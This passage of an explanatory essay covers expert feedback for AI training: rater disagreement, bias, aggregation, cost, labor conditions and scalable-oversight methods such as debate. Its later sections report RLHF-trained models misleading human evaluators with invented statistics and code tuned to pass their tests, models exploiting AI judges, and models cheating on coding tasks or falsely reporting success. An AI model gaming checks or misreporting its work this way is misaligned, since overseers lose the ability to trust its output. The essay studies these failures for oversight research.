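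*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. By its calculation, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case and included real differences in quality between replies.

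Even such small differences in strictness can matter for averages. In the formula, these results give an *s*² of 0.0043 and a *w*² of 0.1477. So once each physician has graded more than about 34 cases, differences in strictness add more error to an average pass rate than everything that varies from case to case.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important details, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, they disagreed on 13.4%, so uncertain medical knowledge made almost no difference. Developers could reduce some disagreement by giving experts more context, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

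#### OpenAI's clinician panel

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated models' replies, and advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and used the guides in training.

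Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies to deliberately difficult conversations. Compared with the older GPT-4o, the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42% fewer about emotional reliance on AI, and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, 74% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, compared with about 0.8 for Google's advertising experts.

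The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the clinicians' feedback, because the two models differ in many other ways. The raters also came from the same network as the clinicians who helped shape the new model. A bias shared by that network would make its replies look better to the raters without making them better for users.

#### Psychiatrists with different standards

Agreement was much lower in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three US-trained psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They had first spent 90 minutes practising with the scale and discussing their differences. The study measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies.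 The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

Agreement was lowest on how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI. One psychiatrist's ratings averaged 3.8 and another's 2.1, with the second giving a 2 to 92% of replies. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More ratings from these two would only measure the gap between them more precisely.

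The three psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. A rating typically differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. Ratings from three people are enough to show that this can happen, but not how common it is.

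Other experts have agreed much more closely on similar subjects. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated the safety of chatbot conversations reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports agreement of 0.87 between two lawyers who graded with detailed lists of legal issues. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts who judged whether AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act reached only 0.65.

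How much experts agree therefore depends heavily on the task and the instructions. A detailed rubric can raise agreement by removing ambiguity, but also by deciding disputed questions in advance. The psychiatrists' scores would have been closer if their instructions had required an explicit reminder about AI, because whoever wrote the instructions would have settled that question for them.

#### Lawyers and hard cases

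A court sometimes applies a law without naming it. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts and AI models could recognise this in French court decisions. Two legally trained researchers judged 1,015 pairs, each a passage from a decision and an article of the Civil Code. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.33. One found 508 hidden applications of the law and the other 681. A third researcher settled the disputes, siding with the stricter colleague 73.5% of the time, for a final count of 450 applications. A more lenient adjudicator could have produced very different labels for the same pairs.

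Disputed cases made up 56% of the cases where the final answer was no, but two thirds of the false alarms made by the best combination of models. A disputed case was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as an undisputed one to cause a false alarm.

These were unusually hard cases. The researchers had used another AI model, o3, to find pairs that looked like hidden applications. When they checked 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same two experts agreed on 98. Active learning favours hard cases like these, so developers who ask only one expert about each case may not notice that another would have answered differently.

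### How experts' habits reach the model

In intensive care, a model's assessment of a patient can depend heavily on which doctor labelled its training data. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had each judged how ill the patients were in the same 60 cases. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another source. The average kappa between two models was 0.255, and for some pairs it was about zero, the level expected by chance. Each model had only 60 training cases, however, so the models may have exaggerated the differences between the consultants.

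Models can also pick up the opinions of lay raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate AI replies to prompts about gender. Women found the replies more toxic than men did, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups.

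Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored 3.4 percentage points lower on toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. Replies from models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those from models trained on conservatives' ratings. An AI model scored the replies. The differences are small, but they came from groups of ordinary raters who also disagreed a great deal among themselves.

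Raters' taste in words may spread in the same way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model. The version that Meta had trained on human preferences used "nuanced" about 84 times as often in scientific abstracts. To test whether raters were responsible, the researchers recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. The participants compared two abstracts on the same subject and picked the one with more of the words Llama overuses 52.4% of the time.

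A preference this slight is hard to notice in any one rater, but training on many comparisons could amplify it. The experiment can't show whether the preference is particular to these raters, because it included no raters from elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out other causes, since the two versions of Llama differ in more than preference training.

### Who gets recruited

The shared slant depends on where developers look for experts. Figures on the experts themselves are scarce, but the tests developers use give some indication. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical benchmarks for AI, most of them from 2025 or 2026. US institutions released 37% of them and Chinese institutions 32%. English appeared in 88% of the benchmarks and Spanish in about 4%. These figures count benchmarks rather than experts, and an American institution can recruit physicians abroad.

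OpenAI drew its panel from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. But the number of countries doesn't show how many clinicians came from each. If most had trained in a few rich countries, they could still favour advice that assumes patients have a specialist nearby and an insurer to pay for the visit.

Coverage also varies between professions. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, reports in *A benchmark map of the US economy* that a provisional list of 29 benchmarks meaningfully covers 208 of 923 occupations. These include 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do. The map doesn't describe training data, but if developers recruit experts for training along similar lines, an AI legal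 assistant could learn what lawyers want from a document without learning what a court clerk needs to process it.

Even within a well-covered field, not everyone with relevant experience is a professional. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may judge an AI's behaviour by different standards than psychiatrists do.

The developer that employs the experts can also introduce a slant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. OpenAI's researchers preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That is a sensible way to extend the designers' judgment to more cases than they can check. A company that selected experts this way and then presented them as independent would be misleading people, because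 it would still be making the decisions while appearing to share responsibility for them.

### Whether anyone is an expert on values

Recruiting better experts helps only if their judgment deserves extra weight, which is disputed for questions of value. C. D. Broad and other philosophers denied that moral philosophers have special knowledge of what people ought to do. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972), arguing that accepted moral codes don't settle every case, so people often have to work out what is right. To do this well, they need to gather the relevant facts, use concepts clearly, argue validly and keep their own interests from biasing them. He concluded that someone with training in moral argument and time to think should, on average, reach better-founded conclusions than someone without either.

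Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested part of this claim in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. They asked philosophers and other people to judge pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by diverting the trolley towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other participants, and influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted among specialists and among philosophers the researchers had encouraged to reflect.

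Defenders of moral expertise can reply that other experts have similar weaknesses. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, physicians' preference between surgery and radiation for lung cancer depended on whether they read about the chances of survival or of death, but nobody concludes from this that physicians know nothing about cancer. Ethicists may also do better when they write out an argument and colleagues criticise it than when they react to a short puzzle. But a physician's advice can be checked against what happens to patients, and there is no comparable test of an ethicist's advice. The experiments make it harder to assume that training helps, though they don't refute Singer.

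Robert Veatch's *Generalization of Expertise* (1973) argues that technical knowledge doesn't give an expert authority over values, an objection that applies even if the expert is perfectly reliable. Suppose a surgeon knows that an operation relieves hand pain in 90% of patients and leaves 5% with permanent numbness. A pianist might refuse the operation and a retired teacher might accept it, and both could be right. Knowing the risks doesn't give the surgeon authority over how either patient should weigh them.

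One reply is that clinical experience teaches people about values as well as facts. A surgeon who has followed hundreds of patients may know that most of them get used to numbness, while a patient facing the decision may overestimate how much it would bother them. This is a good reason to listen to the surgeon, but the patient can consider it and still refuse. David Estlund makes a similar point about politics in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

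Coyne applies a related distinction to the design of AI training. Both what raters contribute and what their disagreement means depend on the question they are asked.

| What raters contribute | Example | Who should judge | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' preferences, applied to more cases | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Usually a mistake by the rater |
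| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | People with expertise in the field | Usually an error by someone |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is this word offensive? | A representative sample | A real difference to record |
| Authority to decide | Should the system take sides on a political controversy? | A random, representative group | A conflict to settle by a fair procedure |

On this view, developers should not remove raters for disagreeing when they want to learn what a community thinks. They should also be cautious about treating ethicists' agreement as enough to settle a question. GenEth's five ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, but even if they had agreed, the patients would still have had a claim to decide.

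### Larger and more varied pools

Adding experts reduces the error from lasting differences between individual experts, but a bias that the whole pool shares remains unless the new experts come from groups the pool lacked. Suppose a hospital serves two communities and wants to give them equal weight. Clinicians from the first would score a certain kind of draft 60 on average, and clinicians from the second would score it 70, so the target is 65. The standard deviation within each community is 10, and each clinician scores enough drafts to make noise negligible.

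| Pool of ten clinicians | Slant | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the first community and one from the second, simple average | −4 | 5.1 |
| The same ten, with half the weight for each community | 0 | 5.3 |
| Five from each community | 0 | 3.2 |

Reweighting removes the slant but gives one clinician half the influence, so that person's quirks become a source of error instead. Recruiting evenly across communities solves both problems, but a pool can only be balanced on characteristics that someone thought to record. An even mix of communities would not correct a slant that all ten clinicians had picked up from the same hospital.

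Larger pools can also make training harder. In simulated robot tasks reported in *PrefMoE* (2026), a single preference model did worse when the same number of comparisons came from 100 annotators with differing criteria instead of 10. A model that divided the work among several specialised networks handled the larger pool much better. If people want incompatible things, a more representative pool will show this more clearly, but developers still have to decide what the system should do.

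### Averaging, voting and keeping disagreement

Suppose five clinicians rate a draft that leaves out rare complications. Their scores, from 1 to 5, are 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1. The outcome depends on the method of combining them:

| Method | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.2, a mediocre draft | No clinician thought it mediocre |
| Majority vote on whether to send it | Send | Two clinicians objected strongly |
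| Lowest score | 1, do not send | Most clinicians thought it good |
| Keep all five scores | Three for, two against | Nothing, but the hospital still needs a decision |

Majority voting works well for factual questions when experts make independent mistakes. If each of five experts is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each expert's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more experts with the same misconception makes the result worse.

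In the intensive care study, majority votes consistently produced suboptimal models. Sylolypavan and colleagues usually got the best results by first dropping consultants whose ratings a model could not learn to predict. This helps if those ratings were careless, but it could also drop a consultant who notices subtle signs and keep one who consistently applies a crude rule.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, again using an AI model to measure how much training reduced toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced it most (0.242 on their scale), followed by using the average rating (0.229), the majority vote (0.158), one rater chosen at random (0.146) and only the cases on which everyone agreed (0.039). Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, but averaging did nearly as well, so most of the benefit may come from using information that a vote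 discards. Discarding every disputed case was clearly a mistake, although it also left the models with less data.

A model can learn to predict each rater separately, so the developer can decide later whose judgments to follow. Coyne describes jury learning, a 2022 method in which the developer specifies which groups should decide a case and in what proportions. For example, a crisis service could give more weight to clinicians who put immediate safety first. Choosing the jury is still a value judgment, but other people can see it and object to it, which is difficult when the ratings are simply averaged.

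Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and storing it with their ratings. They also suggest treating disagreement as a warning, so that a system behaves more cautiously or refers the case to a person. This fits the legal results, where models made more false alarms on disputed cases. But a system that becomes evasive whenever experts differ may harm a frightened patient, so someone still has to decide which response is cautious.

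### Dividing questions between experts and the public

Coyne recommends separate training procedures for different kinds of question instead of one overall rating. At the hospital, anaesthetists could decide how long patients must fast, while a representative group of patients decides how much the system should say about unlikely complications. This would answer Veatch's objection, since clinicians would estimate the risks without also deciding how much those risks matter.

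*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of public input. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and a language model then applied those principles during training. The resulting chatbot was about as capable as one trained on principles from the AI company Anthropic, and it showed less social bias in tests. The experiment shows that developers can turn public input into a working model, but not that the public made better choices on difficult medical questions. Participants would need to understand the options before they could do so.

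Many real questions are hard to divide. An expert who answers yes to "Is this draft safe to send?" has judged both the probability of harm and how much harm is acceptable, so developers would need to ask about each separately. Even then, when two values conflict, such as honesty and reassurance, someone has to decide how much each should count. Coyne treats that as a further question for the designers, experts or the public.

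A representative group can overlook minorities too. If 5% of patients need their messages in another language, a sample of 20 patients would include one of them on average, and the other 19 could outvote that person every time. Developers could recruit extra people from the groups that a decision affects most, or require those groups' consent for certain rules.

### Appeals by the people affected

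An appeal process lets people who were not recruited as experts object to what the system does. A patient could object that the system left out a complication they would have wanted to know about, or assumed they could easily see a specialist. Many similar complaints from one group would suggest a bias that agreement among the experts could not reveal. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

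A useful appeal has to reach someone other than the experts whose judgment is in question, and it has to be able to change the system as well as the individual decision. Trained weights take longer to correct than an explicit rule, so if the fault lies there, other patients will receive the same kind of reply in the meantime.

Complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because people complain only if they notice that something is wrong and have the time and confidence to say so. A patient who never learns that a risk was omitted, for example, won't complain about it. Developers would also need to survey a random sample of the people affected.

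## How far expert supervision can scale

A larger and more varied panel of experts costs more, and even a large panel can check only part of what a heavily used AI system produces. More money and careful sampling can ease this limit. Work that is too difficult for the experts to judge is a harder problem, because they will give wrong feedback however many hours they are paid for.

### What expert judgments cost

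A project that needed 150,000 expert judgments, at ten minutes each, would take 25,000 hours, or 12.5 years of full-time work for one person. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, where an AI model played the expert, written critiques cut the number of judgments needed by up to a factor of twenty. The same reduction here would leave 7,500 judgments, or 1,250 hours.

Pay for experts varies widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), by Tara Milutis, describes specialists earning $150 an hour or more to train AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

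| Expert judgments | Hours at ten minutes each | Cost at $150 an hour | Cost at $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 25,000 | $3.75 million | $10 million |
| 7,500 | 1,250 | $187,500 | $500,000 |

A leading AI company can afford the option in either row, but a hospital that wants to adapt a drafting system to its own patients probably can't afford the one in the first row.

Some judgments also take longer than others, so counting them can misstate the work involved. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) hired crowdworkers to check the accuracy of single sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. The workers rated about 25 sentences an hour across the whole set, but only about 14 an hour on the sentences that an AI checker was less sure about. Most people in the slower group also had AI-generated material to read, which may explain part of the difference.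 Still, sending experts only the hard cases probably cuts their time by a smaller proportion than it cuts the number of cases.

AI output is growing very quickly. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, a figure from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to review 45 times as much at the same pace.

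Feedback doesn't have to grow in proportion to output, however. Auditing 300 randomly chosen drafts gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for nine million drafts as for the 9,000 in the earlier example. But if 2% of the nine million are wrong, the audit leaves nearly 180,000 mistakes undiscovered. So a few experts can measure how well a very productive system works, but they can't protect everyone it affects.

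### The market for expert feedback

Supplying expert feedback has become an industry. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do the work for an article in The Verge and New York Magazine. Mercor told him that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its competitor Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees. Only some of these people can work on any given project, since one that needs anaesthetists can't use Mercor's chefs or private detectives. The 25,000 hours of work above would take 50 minutes from each person on Mercor's platform, but only if all of them were qualified to do it.

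The workers Dzieza interviewed did several kinds of task:

- They wrote rubrics, checked other people's, or used them to grade a model's answers.
- They wrote ideal answers, sometimes with a step-by-step explanation in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud.
- They looked for "stumpers", which are requests that make the current model fail.
- They spent days role-playing a company's staff, producing a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts in which another team could then test a model.

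The search for stumpers is a form of interactive learning, because the model's current weaknesses determine what the experts work on next. But the experts usually don't know which company's model they are training or what the project is for. The physician in Davis's demonstration could see at once whether a new rule had fixed the diagnosis, whereas an expert who writes a rubric for an unnamed client may never find out whether it taught the model the right thing.

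#### Insecure work

Dzieza interviewed a writer he calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and took a job writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. The project stopped two days after she started. A later project was nearly the same, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to stump the model, with no extra time. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

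Large projects can also end suddenly. Futurism's *Short Changed* cites a Business Insider report that Mercor closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Contractors had expected it to run until at least the end of the year.

Many of these professionals also worry that they are training their replacements. A video editor who rates clips for Mercor joked to the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Futurism quotes, "I'm training AI to take my job someday". Others had lost work to AI before they started training it, including a television writer whose former employer now drafts episodes with ChatGPT.

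The supply of experts may depend partly on a poor job market. Milutis lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates among the workers. Dzieza reports that postings on the job site Handshake fell by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job rose by 26%. If hiring recovered, developers might have to pay more for the same expertise.

#### Feedback written with AI

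Time pressure can make expert feedback worse. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

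The data companies forbid experts from submitting AI-written work, since clients are paying for human judgment, and staff told Dzieza that they are constantly filtering it out. His interviews show that some of it comes from qualified people, but not how much gets through. Any that does is AI feedback labeled as a human expert's. Developers who use it may train their model on another model's standards while believing those standards are a professional's.

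Recorded hours can also be misleading. The television writer read his instructions with the timer off and kept working unpaid when he ran over the limit, because he feared losing his place on the project. A company that planned future work from such records would underestimate how long careful feedback takes.

Even permitted AI help may make experts' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test with one paper submitted to a machine learning conference. The paper's four original reviewers gave it scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four new reviewers, who all read the same ChatGPT critique, gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The narrower range could be due to chance, since the test used one paper and different people in each group. But if experts agree because they have read the same AI critique, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

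### When training makes mistakes more convincing

A model trained on human approval can improve its score by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happened with two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

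The researchers trained the models with rewards that imitated human judgment. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

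People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after training. The researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
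|---|---|---|
| Questions, assessments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

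The trained question-answering model gave invented statistics and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. The evaluators tried just as hard as before and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

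When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from rewarding an imperfect imitation of human judgment. An expert with no time limit would probably have caught many of the mistakes, but experts with a long queue of cases also have only minutes for each, which can make even moderately difficult work too hard to judge.

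Newer models still produce misleading work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge and quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results don't measure how often misleading work deceives human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues think many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

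### Giving reviewers AI help

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Most proposals use AI to help the reviewer by pointing out flaws, arguing the other side or dividing the work into smaller pieces.

#### Critiques and evidence

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. However, the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up as models improve.

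AI critics can also miss serious flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal, and their answers depended partly on which one came first. They also favoured proposals that were specific and followed common practice, even when the specific or conventional detail was the flaw. Reviewing a real proposal is usually harder, because there is no flawless version to compare it with.

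Jain and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of AI help for human reviewers. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that gave the same verdict as its confidence. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the crowdworkers' majority vote.

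| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowdworkers judging the 280 least certain | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time without help, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time. These sentences made up 15% of the total, so the 11-point difference explains the overall gain of 1.6 points. People still never see the AI's confident mistakes.

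Showing people search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but made no significant difference on those it had got wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a persuasive explanation could lead reviewers to always defer to the AI.

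The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, crowdworkers without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% (both figures are for individual ratings). The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Experts start with more knowledge than crowdworkers, so these kinds of help may fail to benefit them, or make them less accurate, from the start. Experts can still be misled, as the physicians who missed errors in AI-drafted replies were.

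This suggests showing a clinician checking a draft the passage from the hospital's fasting guideline next to the relevant sentence, without a verdict. The clinician can then quickly see whether the two match, but still has to make the decision.

#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The method relies on the idea, from a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, that refuting a lie should be easier than lying convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

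Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 judges without relevant expertise and asked them questions with two possible answers about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject.

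| What the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The second and fourth rows show statistically significant improvements. The third doesn't, so it is uncertain whether people learned something general about the subject. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

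Debate clearly helped judges who often started out wrong, but 42% of them still chose the wrong answer, which makes their judgments very noisy as training feedback. Developers could use only the more confident judgments, since judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. But raising the threshold to 85% hardly improved accuracy and left only 28% of the judgments.

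Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, and the results varied by model. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to a debate.

Other tests with people have been less encouraging. Jain and colleagues also showed crowdworkers two opposing AI cases for each sentence, but the crowdworkers did no better than without help. Carro and colleagues note that debate has generally worked best when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. One reason may be that an opponent can quote what a misleading adviser would leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier single-adviser sessions in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser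 had obscured the relevant evidence. The paper also warns that some mathematical guarantees for debate assume that the verifier does every check correctly, which people don't always do.

Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model solved mathematics problems while another criticised its answers, and a weaker AI judge decided between them. The judge remained reliable throughout training, which recovered 45% of the performance gap. The main difficulty was keeping the two sides balanced, because an unconstrained critic could learn to exploit the judge. The paper didn't test human judges, and its mathematics problems had answers that a program could check.

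None of these debate experiments used specialists to judge work in their own field, where they might spot weak arguments more easily or be more attached to their first opinion.

#### Splitting a task into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a long piece of work may still be able to check its parts. Jain and colleagues' AI checker does this on a small scale by splitting each sentence into factual claims and looking for evidence on each. In a patient message, one person could check the dose, another the fasting time and a third the date of the follow-up appointment.

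Checking a reply part by part can miss faults in the whole. Every sentence in a reply to a patient can be true while the reply omits the most important warning or frightens them. Someone also has to combine the separate checks into one conclusion, which Bowkis and colleagues see as a major weakness when the checks share assumptions.

Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would make them all miss it. The chance of missing the fault rises to about 10%, more than 300 times as high. A reviewer who examined each test separately could find nothing wrong and still greatly underestimate the risk.

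### Where a program can replace the expert

For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of an expert. Lean, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, along with a Lean version of the proof (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

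Automatic checking can handle work that is both long and difficult. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math (2026) announced a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one expert would need 2,500 hours to read it and might still miss mistakes. The project found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. People still have to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

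Software tests are less conclusive. A program can pass every available test and still fail in other situations, as Wen and colleagues' programs did. The quality of the result depends on whether the tests cover what users need, and people still have to judge that.

No program can check whether an outcome is good. According to Dzieza, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on experts who write detailed standards, largely because a computer can test whether code runs but has no objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Written standards make an expert's judgment easier to apply, but they don't make it correct.

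Bowkis and colleagues call tasks crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define what a bus looks like, but they recognise one in a picture. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise.

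Real-world results can reveal some of the errors a checker would catch. A hospital can find out whether patients who received a particular fasting instruction arrived ready for surgery, and correct the system if they didn't. This is slow and lets some mistakes reach patients, so it suits errors that are common and not too harmful. It works less well for a rare complication that a reply failed to mention, and not at all if the first serious failure would be catastrophic.

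### Whether a few expert judgments can go a long way

Optimists expect models to learn from a small number of cases supervised by experts and extend what they learn to the rest. Several results support this. Google's advertising experts improved a model with a few hundred labels, and models trained on expert-written rubrics also did better on outside tests. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) turned experts' reasoning about AI-written news into detailed standards for AI judges. These judges matched the experts' consensus on the quality of cited sources and the neutrality of replies, where they did much better than AI judges without the standards.

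Success of this kind shows that models can extend expert judgment to more cases of similar difficulty. Researchers could confirm the success because experts could still judge the results or the tests had known answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers of very advanced AI would have to train a system on tasks that people can check and then trust it on tasks that nobody can check, which means predicting how it will behave without being able to measure the result.

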